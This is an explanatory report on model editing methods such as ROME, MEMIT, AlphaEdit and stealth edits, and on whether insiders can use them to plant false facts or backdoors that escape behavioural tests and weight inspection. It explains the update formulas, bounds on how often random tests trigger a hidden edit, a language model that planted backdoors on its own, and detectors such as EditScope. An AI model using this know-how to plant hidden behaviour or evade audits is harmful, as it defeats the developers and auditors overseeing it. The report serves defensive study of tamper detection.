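# Whether making AI models easier to edit makes insider tampering easier to hide

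## What counts as an edit, an insider and a hidden change

Model editing means changing one behaviour of a trained AI model by altering a small part of it, instead of retraining the whole model. Developers edit models because some of the many facts language models hold are wrong from the start or soon go out of date, and retraining is slow and expensive. Editing also creates a security problem, because an employee can use the same methods to corrupt a model just as easily and precisely. It is not obvious whether better editing tools also make this corruption harder to find.

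*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the chancellor of Germany as an example. An older model answers "Olaf Scholz", and an engineer edits it to answer "Friedrich Merz". The method works whether or not the new answer is true. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with *PoisonGPT*, an altered copy of the open model GPT-J-6B. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it named Yuri Gagarin when asked who first landed on the moon, but behaved normally most of the time. The company had used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023). Researchers had published that technique the year before, in work on how models store facts and how to change them.

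Mithril Security was an outsider, so it had to upload its model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under a name close to a real one and hope that somebody would download it. An employee of the developer would not need this disguise, because they would make a false edit by the same route and with the same permission as the true ones.

### What there is to change

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine what it does. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one moment. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token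 Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the step, which in words is:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is usually called the residual stream. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model scores the vector against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

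Much of model editing changes the feed-forward layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) reports that the separate pieces these layers add often stand for concepts a person can recognise, and that they make related words more likely. The ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats one feed-forward matrix as a memory of keys and values, in which a pattern in the incoming vector, such as the one for a person's name, retrieves a stored output. ROME changes a fact by adding the product of a column vector *u* and a row vector *v* to that matrix, which is a rank-one edit. This shifts the matrix's output for an input *x* by *u* times the dot product of *v* and *x*, so the output barely changes when that dot product is close to zero.

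A rank-one edit can alter all 64 million entries of a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, yet about 20,000 numbers describe the whole change.

Fine-tuning is the broader method: the developer continues training the model on chosen examples, and a full fine-tune can change all the weights of the layers. An adapter is a small set of added weights that people can store and remove separately; LoRA is the common kind. In *Position*, a paper on the dangers of editing, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare what it takes to change a single fact. By their figures, full fine-tuning needs thousands of examples and modifies all of the weights, LoRA needs hundreds and adds roughly 1 per cent to the model's size, and ROME needs one and modifies at most 1 per cent of the weights.

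Behaviour can also change without any change to the weights. A system prompt is fixed text that the developer places before whatever the user writes, and xAI traced misbehaviour by its chatbot Grok in 2025 to unauthorised changes to the system prompt. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) deals with edits made only by adding text. A sentence asserting the new "fact", placed before the question, can be enough to change the answer, and the user need never see it.

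A false fact is about the simplest thing to plant. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) built models that wrote ordinary code unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, in which case the code sent its web requests to a different host. A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to advance one party's interests without saying so. It needs no trigger. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard it as the most severe long-term threat.

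### Where an insider can reach in

An insider is a person with legitimate access to a developer's models, data, code or configuration. Tampering is a change that the developer did not authorise, or one whose real effect someone hid from the people who approved it. The second case matters a good deal because insiders often have approval to make some kind of change.

| Place | What the insider alters | Access it takes |
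|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text ahead of every conversation | Write access to the live configuration |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Permission to fine-tune, and to attach the result to the deployed model |
| Weights | Part of an existing checkpoint | Write access to the stored checkpoint |
| Whole checkpoint | The file itself, replaced by another model | Access to deployment infrastructure |
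| Training data | Examples for the model to learn from | None for public web text; internal access for most later-stage data |
| Training code and evaluators | Programs that run the training or score its results | Write access to the code |

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) want developers to tell regulators roughly how many people have each kind of access, counting separately those who can prompt a model, fine-tune it or handle its weights. Besides the model itself, they list synthetic training data, the training code and the AI systems that grade other AI systems as things a rogue employee might corrupt. The rows of the table also differ in how much control they give. Someone who plants text on the public web cannot know whether it will get through the developer's filters, whereas someone who writes to a checkpoint can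 test the result before anyone else sees it. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless rank poisoned training data as a greater threat than direct changes to weights, because they think direct changes are easier to detect.

Who the insider is matters as much as where the change goes. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training pipelines, data and weights, and that their actions are less visible than an executive's. A junior engineer can make the change but usually has to get it past someone else.

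The person who approves releases may never work directly with the model's weights, and decides based on a description, some test results and perhaps a summary of what changed. An insider has to get a hidden change past this review, unless the insider is the approver. In that case the review offers no protection, and the insider only has to deceive later auditors.

Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders may have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review itself. Even a very good test is weak protection against such leaders if the company runs it on itself.

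The leading companies have not solved any of these problems. Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had achieved. Youssef and colleagues, who write mostly about models that strangers download, think the companies that build models are unlikely to be victims of malicious editing unless the attacker is an employee.

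### Hidden from whom, and where

A change can be invisible in one place and plain in another, so "easier to hide" means little until someone names the place.

The usual way to look for a hidden change is a behavioural test, in which the tester sends the model prompts and reads the answers. Bulut stresses that this exposes a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger. If a change affects one prompt in a million, a test of ten thousand prompts drawn at random from the same population will miss it about 99 times in 100. But a narrow trigger also limits the harm an attacker can do. Banerjee, in a companion essay to the policy report, imagines a model that writes insecure code whenever it reads the text "var_47". The backdoor might be easy to hide, but it harms only projects that contain that text.

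The altered weights, by contrast, contain whatever produces the planted behaviour whether or not the trigger is present, so a checker who could read them would not have to guess the trigger. It is uncertain whether a checker can read weights well enough to do this, and there are limits in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors, for certain kinds of model, that are undetectable even to someone who has the full weights and the training data.

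If the checker also has an earlier version of the model that they trust, they can subtract the old weights from the new ones. The result, called the weight difference, shows only what changed. But if the developer fine-tuned the model for legitimate reasons between the two versions, the weight difference will contain both the approved change and the planted one.

Records include logs of who did what, stored checkpoints, and hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes. A hash can prove that a file is not the one somebody approved, but it cannot show what the alteration does. Records help only if someone consults them. Developers routinely save checkpoints along with measurements of how well each one performs, but Banerjee would not be surprised if companies in a hurry skip comparing them.

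No reviewer or tool can identify tampering from a model's weights alone, because it depends on what was supposed to change. Bulut gives the example of a team that asks a supplier to move its code to a new internal domain. The updated model then redirects web requests to another host, by design. The change is maintenance if that request is on file, but the same weights would be an attack without it. The reviewer therefore also needs a statement of the intended change that they can trust. A detector that only finds edits would be of limited use to a developer that edits its models every week, since it would flag all the honest edits too.

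### Easier in what sense

Editability is how little effort it takes to change one of a model's behaviours, and how precisely that can be done without changing the others. People who call a model "easy to edit" may mean that edits take less effort, are more precise, happen more often or can be made by more people. Some of these make tampering easier to hide, while others make it harder.

Being able to edit a model quickly and with little compute helps an attacker who has little time, but it also helps the checker. Youssef and colleagues trained their method for tracing edits on 600 edited matrices they had made themselves, which would have been impractical if each edit had required a training run.

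Frequent editing can also make tampering either easier or harder to hide. A bad change is harder to spot among many small approved ones, and reviewers get tired. But in their position paper, Youssef and colleagues cite work in which repeated edits with ROME and a related method made a model forget the earlier edits and eventually become unusable, which any ordinary test would detect. They expect better methods to fix this.

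The number of people who can edit models has grown fastest recently. Public software libraries already let users with modest programming skill apply the standard methods. In 2026 researchers at MIT went further with what they call weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads and writes another network's weights in response to a plain-language request. In one of their results, reported in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent after edits to 0.016 per cent of its weights. However, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, relay a critic's finding that the edit stopped the model from looping and did not make it better at mathematics.

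Wider access has not made edits more precise. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, concludes that language models still cannot make a precise change to a large model without doing serious damage elsewhere in it. For now, a newcomer who edits weights with an AI's help may well leave more visible damage than an expert using an older tool.

### Two opposed expectations

The disagreement is about precision. One hypothesis, which Youssef and colleagues argue for in the position paper, is that precise edits disturb less and so attract less notice. They call editing methods "stealthy". A good edit changes the answer to the target question and its paraphrases and leaves other answers alone. Developers of editing methods measure this and work to improve it, so as the methods get better, edits affect unrelated tests less. Ordinary fine-tuning to change a fact tends to damage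 other knowledge, which a tester could find. The edited model also runs no slower than the original and has no extra parts. Finally, they argue that altering such a small share of the weights makes it difficult to tell that anyone has edited the model.

The rival hypothesis is that a localised change stands out, especially in an orderly model. An edit has to be strong enough to override what the model learned in training, and if the whole change is made in one matrix, the new content should be over-represented there. A checker would then know what kind of irregularity to look for. The same research group followed this reasoning in its later tracing study, and Youssef and colleagues recovered the planted answer from the altered weights with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without knowing the question.

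The nearest thing to a demonstration of the "orderly model" part of the hypothesis is a toy example. Goworek and colleagues had the language model GPT-6 Astra write a network that plays the video game Breakout. Two language models, working separately, then each translated the finished network back into a short program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. An extra rule in a network like that should appear as extra lines in the program. Networks produced by ordinary training are much less tidy.

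Some of the support for this second view is weaker than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne write that direct changes to weights leave "clear forensic signatures", but their examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise. These crude forms of sabotage leave rows of zeros or a sudden loss of performance, while an edit like the one about Gagarin leaves neither.

The two hypotheses are compatible as long as the first concerns behaviour and the second concerns weights. They conflict over whether altering few weights makes an edit hard to find by inspection. The share of weights altered is probably the wrong measure of this, since a small change with a regular form may be easier to recognise than a large diffuse one. It is unclear whether that regularity would survive an attacker who tried to remove it. Youssef and colleagues traced edits made with standard, published methods, and Bulut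 did not test an attacker who knew how the detector worked, as an insider at the company that runs it might.

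## What makes a model easy to edit, and why precise edits pass ordinary tests

Changing one fact in a model without retraining it requires knowing which weights hold the fact and altering them so that little else changes. Researchers call this approach locate-and-edit. These methods have become more precise since 2022, which makes a dishonest edit harder to detect with ordinary tests, meaning standard benchmarks or sampled prompts that weren't written to check for a particular edit.

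### Locating a fact

ROME, the method behind the false Gagarin answer, grew out of an experiment called causal tracing, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal vectors while it answered "Seattle". They ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which tended to make the answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, putting back one of the recorded vectors each time, to see which ones restored the correct answer.

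Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, which gave them a small part of the model to target with edits.

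### The ROME update

ROME works on the second weight matrix of one such feed-forward layer. It takes the key that stands for the subject, works out the value that would lead the model to the new answer, and changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- *W* is the matrix before the edit, and *W′* is the matrix after it.
- *k* is the key, the vector that reaches the matrix when the model has just read the subject's name, averaged over several lead-in texts.
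- *v* is the value, the output that makes the model give the new answer.
- *C* is a square matrix that summarises the keys already in use. If those keys are the columns of a matrix *K*, then C = KKᵀ. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. *C⁻¹* is its inverse.
- *Λ* is a column vector: the gap between the output wanted and the present output, divided by a single number.
- The raised *ᵀ* turns a column into a row.

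Multiplying the new matrix by the key gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. Many other matrices would also map k to v, but ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for existing keys least, measured by total squared error. The *C⁻¹* term does this by tilting the row vector away from directions in which those keys have large components.

A two-by-two example shows the whole procedure. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). The current output for k is (1, 0), so the gap between it and v is (0, 1). *C⁻¹k* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (0, 1). The column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0) is a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to *W* gives a new matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

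The key (1, 0) now returns (1, 1), while the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). The difference between the two matrices has rank one because it is a single column times a single row. The edit also changes the outputs for keys between these two. The key (0.6, 0.8) used to return itself and now returns (0.6, 1.4), because it overlaps with the edited key by 0.6 and picks up that fraction of the change. In a real model, the keys of related subjects overlap in the same way, which causes much of the collateral damage.

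To measure that damage, the researchers compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with test questions for each. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in 100 per cent of cases, after rounding, and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. They also tested the model on similar subjects for which the old answer was still correct. It preferred the correct answer 75.4 per cent of the time after the edit, down from 78.1 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that score to 40.4 per cent.

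The test questions determine how much of this a tester sees. An older test set, zsRE, checks each edit against one unrelated fact chosen at random. Fine-tuning lowered the score on those facts only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent, although in CounterFact the same method made the model lose nearly half of its correct answers about nearby subjects. The researchers warn that random facts are a poor measure of damage. Their automatic fluency measure also failed to show a difference that human readers noticed: fifteen volunteers who compared samples of text judged ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from a restrained form of fine-tuning.

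### Many edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, in one direction. Teaching a model where the Space Needle is and teaching it that the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle take separate edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, which solves for thousands of keys and values together and spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had installed 96.7 per cent of the new facts, and the score on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left that score at 0.9 per cent. Someone inspecting the weights would also find that a batch of MEMIT edits is not a rank-one change, as a ROME edit is, although a single MEMIT edit is still rank-one in each layer it alters.

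MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so it can lose some of the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes that trade-off for a chosen set of facts. It collects the keys for 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia and finds the directions that those keys do not use, called the null space. It then makes each update respond only to those directions, which provably leaves the outputs for the preserved keys unchanged. In practice the guarantee is approximate, because the method also treats directions that the keys barely use as unused.

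The two-by-two example also shows that AlphaEdit can disturb keys that nobody listed for preservation. Suppose the list contains only (0.6, 0.8), which the plain edit disturbed. Leaving aside a term that keeps updates small, AlphaEdit would produce a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.25). This matrix returns (1, 1) for the edited key and (0.6, 0.8) for the preserved one, as intended. But the unlisted key (0, 1) now returns (0, 0.25). If the list had included both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), AlphaEdit could not have made the edit, because preserving two independent keys in two dimensions leaves no direction free to change.

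Fang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, after 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence:

| Method | New answer preferred (%) | Correct on nearby subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of these, but it still loses more than 20 points on nearby subjects. The proof covers only the keys on the list, and the neighbours of 2,000 edited facts presumably include many whose keys are not on it.

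### What recent work finds damaged

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results, including that general ability held up to about 3,000 edits, and then kept editing. By 5,000 edits, the share that succeeded on Llama 3 8B had fallen from 99 to 49 per cent, possibly because the free directions were running out. By 10,000, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1. The model had also become worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. On two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, AlphaEdit hardly worked from the start.

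The edited models passed the tests that compare the probabilities of two answers, but they often wrote incoherent text, which a tester who looked only at probabilities would have missed. The researchers could not resolve this problem, which may come from a fault in the published code or from real damage caused by the edits.

Newer editors do less harm to a model's other abilities. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit and another method, RECT, lower scores on programming and difficult science questions, while its own method keeps them stable. *ManiEdit* (2026), which deals with edits to longer passages of text, reports that models edited with two earlier methods fell to near-zero accuracy on three language tests after 100 edits, while models edited with its own method stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of the original after 500. Both papers promote their own methods, so the margins may be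 flattering, but both found that the newer method did less harm.

Nearly all of that damage comes from hundreds or thousands of edits, but someone tampering with a model may need only one. Evidence about single edits is therefore more useful here, and it is less reassuring for the attacker. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the facts around each edit into those that should change with it and those that should stay the same. If an athlete moves to a new team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. Averaged over five editors on GPT-J, only about 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and about 65 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same changed too. AlphaEdit had the highest rate of unwanted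 change, at 71 per cent, despite its guarantee.

This is consistent with ROME's loss of under three points on CounterFact, because the tests cover different neighbours. CounterFact's questions concern other subjects, which have other keys. A question about the same athlete's nationality uses the athlete's own key, whose output the editor has just replaced. The damage from one edit is therefore concentrated in facts about its subject. Someone who suspected a particular subject could find the damage with a handful of questions, but the insider chose the subject, and a general benchmark may contain no questions about it.

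A tester who does not know the subject of an edit can still learn something by reading whole answers. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. The edited model's scores hardly changed from the original's on a standard set of yes-or-no questions about attitudes and personality. The researchers then had both models write free-form answers to the same prompts. One language model proposed descriptions of how the two sets of answers differed, and another tried to use each description to tell which model had written new answers. The researchers kept a description only if it passed a statistical test.

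About 41 of 135 proposed differences passed on the attitude prompts, and about 37 of 50 passed on prompts asking for short profiles of people and groups. The edited model went off topic into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model was also more likely to justify harm or deception, though none of the edits concerned either. At roughly nine cents per proposed difference, a full pass over all three prompt collections would cost about $18.

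This is the best evidence that a behavioural test can expose precise edits even when the tester doesn't know what they were. But it has limits as a defence against an insider. The tester needs an unedited copy for comparison, and Pope and colleagues note that their method may miss rare failures because it samples typical answers. They also made ten edits with the oldest of the methods described here. A single edit with a newer method would probably be harder to detect, and the test would miss an edit that had no effect on typical prompts.

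### The case for a conflict

Edits of that last kind are the subject of the best argument that editability and tamper-evidence conflict. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) aim to correct a model's answer to one prompt while leaving every other answer alone. They object that a ROME or MEMIT edit affects the internal vectors of every input to some degree, as happened with the key (0.6, 0.8) in the small example. Their own edits have a threshold. An edit replaces the answer if the model's internal vector for a prompt is very close to the target prompt's vector, and otherwise contributes almost nothing.

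The remaining worry for an honest engineer is that some unrelated prompt might happen to fall within the threshold. For an attacker the same accident would give the game away. How likely it is depends on how widely the model spreads different prompts apart internally, which Sutton and colleagues measure by a quantity they call intrinsic dimension:

n = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ)

Here *x* and *y* are the internal vectors of two randomly drawn prompts at one chosen layer. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, *P* for probability, and *δ* for a cut-off, which in this setting is a small negative number fixed by the edit's threshold. When the condition in the brackets holds, the two vectors are too close together to separate reliably. This happens with probability 2^−(1+*n*), or for about one pair in two million at *n* = 20. The name comes from the fact that *n* equals *d* when points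 are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions and *δ* is zero.

Their Theorem 2 states that a random prompt activates a given edit with probability at most

2^(−(1+n)/2)

If a random prompt activates the edit with probability *p*, two prompts drawn independently both activate it with probability *p²*. When both do, their vectors lie close to the target's and therefore close to each other. Two random prompts have vectors this close with probability at most 2^−(1+n), so *p²* cannot exceed this figure, and taking the square root gives the bound.

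At n = 20 the bound is about 1 in 1,450, so a tester who ran a million random prompts could expect at most about 690 of them to activate the edit. At n = 40 the bound is about 1 in 1.5 million, and the expected number falls to at most 0.67. Even if the true rate were as high as the bound allows, the tester would see no activations about half the time. Running more prompts is a poor solution because the bound is 1,024 times smaller at n = 40 than at n = 20, and a tester would need 1,024 times as many prompts to keep the same expected number of activations.

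These are upper bounds, and the rates measured in experiments were lower. The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which is not a transformer. They sampled 1,000 edits from each of two sets of factual questions and inserted them one at a time at various depths. In the middle and later layers of all three models, almost no other prompt in the set activated an edit. Early layers were less selective and had low intrinsic dimension, which is consistent with the theorem. Intrinsic dimension was highest about halfway through the models.

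They also tested the same kind of edit as an attack. They assumed an attacker who could change the weights but had no access to the training data, and who in many cases needed no more computing power than a laptop has. They name a "malevolent or disgruntled employee" among the people who might do this. Each attack altered one row of one weight matrix and one column of another. Similar prompts rarely triggered it, and the model's other output changed little. A second theorem gives the same bound with the roles reversed, for a fixed test prompt and a trigger that the attacker picks at random, so a fixed list of test questions does no better than random sampling.

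"Stealth edits to large language models" concludes that "higher editability also implies higher vulnerability to stealth attacks", because the same number, *n*, limits both how much an honest correction disturbs other prompts and how often a random test would trigger a malicious edit. The paper also describes an extra model component that raises *n* so that a developer could make thousands of separate corrections and remove any of them later, but its theorem implies that the component would hold a hidden edit just as well.

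### How far the argument reaches

The theorem gives only an upper limit on how often random prompts activate an edit. A high *n* guarantees that this rate is low, but the rate could still be one in a billion at a low *n* such as 20. A developer who tried to expose tampering by training a model to have a low intrinsic dimension could therefore not be sure that it worked. The training would probably also make the model worse, since a model that represents different prompts by nearly the same vector will have trouble giving them different answers.

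Developers usually need a broader kind of editing than Sutton and colleagues, who want an edit to affect one prompt and no others. Most developers who correct a fact want the correction to hold however the user phrases the question, and would like its consequences to follow too. Such an edit has to respond to many prompts, so a tester has many more chances to trigger it. The proof therefore applies most strongly to the narrowest edits and less to the broad ones that developers mainly need. This is less reassuring than it could be, because intrinsic dimension is a property of the model, and an insider with write access can choose a narrow edit whatever method the developer prefers.

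A narrow trigger does not limit the harm if the attacker can send the triggering prompt. If the model can run code or write to a database, one such prompt may be enough to cause harm. Sutton and colleagues give this as their main reason for concern.

The most important limit of this argument is that it covers only the model's behaviour. Sutton and colleagues call their attacks undetectable in the sense that running prompts through the model is unlikely to reveal them. They did not test whether someone examining the weights could find the altered row and column, and neither theorem addresses this. Youssef and colleagues suggest that the rank-one form of a ROME edit can help identify the layer it changed, and a checker with a trusted earlier copy can also compare the weights. The theorems do not cover records either, and an edit changes the file's hash at any value of *n*.

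Editability conflicts with tamper-evidence in black-box testing with random prompts, and there is a proof of this for single-prompt edits. The proof does not settle whether the two conflict in the other places where tampering could show.

### AI agents as editors

In these cases, how easy a model is to edit depends on the model and on a method that human experts worked out in advance. They had to find the right layer, gather statistics about existing keys and derive an update. This expert work is becoming unnecessary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, report that a cheap language model, working on its own, planted backdoors in small open models in 18 sessions, at an average cost of about $1.74 and with benchmark scores nearly unchanged.

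Models have only recently become able to write a good network's weights from scratch. Goworek and colleagues asked several generations of models to do this for small game-playing networks. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, could not produce a good one. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wrote networks for the game Breakout that scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. It did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions that the researchers had invented, so it was not recalling a network it had seen. It did much worse when no simple rule would solve the task. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about half the time, while a basic method that compares each image with an average digit was right 82 per cent of the time.

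Those results suggest that current models are good at turning an explicit rule into weights but poor at producing the diffuse skills that come from training. A backdoor is closer to an explicit rule, since it can be written as "if this phrase appears, answer that way". However, the successes so far are on small networks and on language models with at most about 3 billion weights.

This weakens the case for designing models to be hard to edit. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, and Suresh and Hariharan tentatively attribute the failures to how those models arrange their matrices and rescale their vectors. These failures don't show that the models are protected, because AlphaEdit relied on assumptions that didn't hold for them, and an agent that can inspect a model and experiment may not need those assumptions. A checkpoint that nobody can edit precisely today may also become editable next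 year as tools improve, even if its weights stay the same.

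## Finding an edit from the altered model alone

A checker without a trusted earlier copy of a model can run the suspect checkpoint and read every weight, but cannot tell what the weights were before. Anyone who downloads a model from a public site is in this position, and so is a developer if an insider could overwrite the stored copies along with the live one.

### Starting from a suspect fact

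Early detectors worked only if the investigator already knew which fact to ask about. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), by the group that later traced edits from weights, describes a classifier that takes a prompt about one fact and predicts whether the model's answer comes from training or from an edit. It uses the model's final hidden state and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. Edited answers tend to stand out because the model gives them unusually high probabilities.

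After training on 126 examples, the classifier had F1 scores of 91 to 98 on ROME edits and 74 to 89 on MEMIT edits. F1 combines the share of edits found with the share of detections that were correct, and guessing scores about 50. The classifier scored 54 to 81 on edits by MEND and MALMEN, which train a second network to compute the weight change.

The classifier did about as well on a fine-tuned relative of the model the researchers had practised on. But the auditor needs a list of facts that someone may have changed, and the researchers assumed they knew the editing method. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes a test that needs only a question and the edited model. It splits the question into tokens in unusual ways, some of which make the model give its answer from before the edit. Both methods help only an auditor who already suspects that a particular fact was changed.

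### Splitting a matrix into components

Youssef and colleagues set out to trace edits without any such list. They rely on singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. Each component responds to one direction in the input, multiplies what it finds there by a fixed strength, and writes the result in one direction in the output:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

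- Each *v* is an input direction and each *u* an output direction, all of length 1.
- Each *σ* is a strength, called a singular value. The sum runs from the strongest component to the weakest.
- The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

Every component is a rank-one matrix, and so is a ROME edit. If the edit is much stronger than anything already in the matrix, the top component will be nearly the same as the edit.

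The two-by-two example used earlier to explain ROME shows this on a small scale. The identity matrix has two components of strength 1. After the edit the strengths are about 1.62 and 0.62, and the stronger component responds mainly to the edited key. If the edit had been ten times as large, the stronger component would have had a strength of about 10.1, and its input and output directions would have been almost exactly those of the edited key, (1, 0), and the added output, (0, 1).

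Real edits tend to be stronger than necessary because the editing method keeps adjusting the new output until the model strongly prefers the new answer. Youssef and colleagues attribute most of their success in finding edits to this excess strength.

### Naming the planted answer

Their tool, EditScope, takes an edited matrix as its input. The researchers put the matrix in its usual place in the model and give the model the same five meaningless tokens every time. They then train the other weights of a single layer until the model responds to each edited matrix with the answer planted in it. They trained the tool on 600 matrices and tested it on 300 new ones.

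They also tried to undo edits by deleting the strongest components of the edited matrix, which requires no training. The table gives both results, and the reversal figures are for ROME edits. r-ROME is a revised version of ROME.

| Model | Planted answer named, ROME (%) | Planted answer named, r-ROME (%) | Original answer restored, 1 component removed (%) | Original answer restored, best of 1 to 15 removed (%) |
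|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 87.1 | 94.5 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 96.5 | 32.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 94.9 | 5.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 88.5 | 31.9 | 62.9 |

EditScope also identified at least 85 per cent of the planted answers when the edits concerned kinds of fact that were missing from its training, such as a person's employer when it had been trained only on facts like birthplaces.

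Reversal works less well on the newer models because the edit is spread across several components. In GPT2-XL, the direction of the top component has a similarity of 0.98 to that of the edit, where 1 is a perfect match. In Llama 3 the similarity is 0.20, and the next few components contain much of the rest of the edit. Presumably the newer matrices already have components about as strong as the edit, so the decomposition mixes the edit with original content. Deleting these mixed components then removes some of the model's original knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, the planted answer still came up in 26 per cent of cases after the researchers removed 13 components.

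*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that ROME and MEMIT edits are detectable but hard to undo without the original model. The table supports this conclusion more for Qwen2.5-7B than for GPT2-XL.

### What the checker must already know

EditScope doesn't use the original matrix of the model under test, but the checker has to know which matrix to examine and which editing method to use for practice edits. Youssef and colleagues also made their practice edits to clean copies of the same models. A checker with a clean copy of the suspect model could simply compare the two. Without one, the checker would have to make practice edits to the suspect model itself or to a closely related model, and the study reports no test of either approach.

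The edited matrix is easy to find in the older models. More than 80 per cent of the rows in a ROME edit to GPT2-XL or GPT-J point the same way, so the edit makes the rows of the whole matrix more alike. For one kind of fact in GPT2-XL, the average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold. In Llama 3, about half of the rows in the edit point one way and half point the opposite way, and the average similarity did not rise significantly.

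The researchers also have a test for whether anyone has edited a matrix at all. They delete between 0 and 15 of its top components, have the model continue 100 unrelated passages each time, and count how many different continuations each passage gets. An unedited GPT-J matrix gave an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, and an edited one gave 2.46. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. The researchers do not give a false positive rate alongside these averages, and a checker would need one before accusing anyone.

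### Gentler edits

EditScope's results depend heavily on the editing method. It identified 99 per cent of the answers inserted with MEND. With MEMIT, it identified 91 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B but only 66 per cent in Mistral 7B. It almost always failed with AlphaEdit, identifying 1.9 per cent in GPT2-XL and 2.8 per cent in Llama 3, even though the researchers had trained it on AlphaEdit edits.

AlphaEdit's changes were also much harder to remove. The best reversal in GPT2-XL deleted 475 components from each edited matrix and restored 81 per cent of the original answers. In Llama 3, the best reversal deleted 2,162 components, more than half of those in the matrix, and restored 64 per cent. Youssef and colleagues think that restricting AlphaEdit's changes to unused directions makes the edit less prominent, so it no longer appears among the strongest components.

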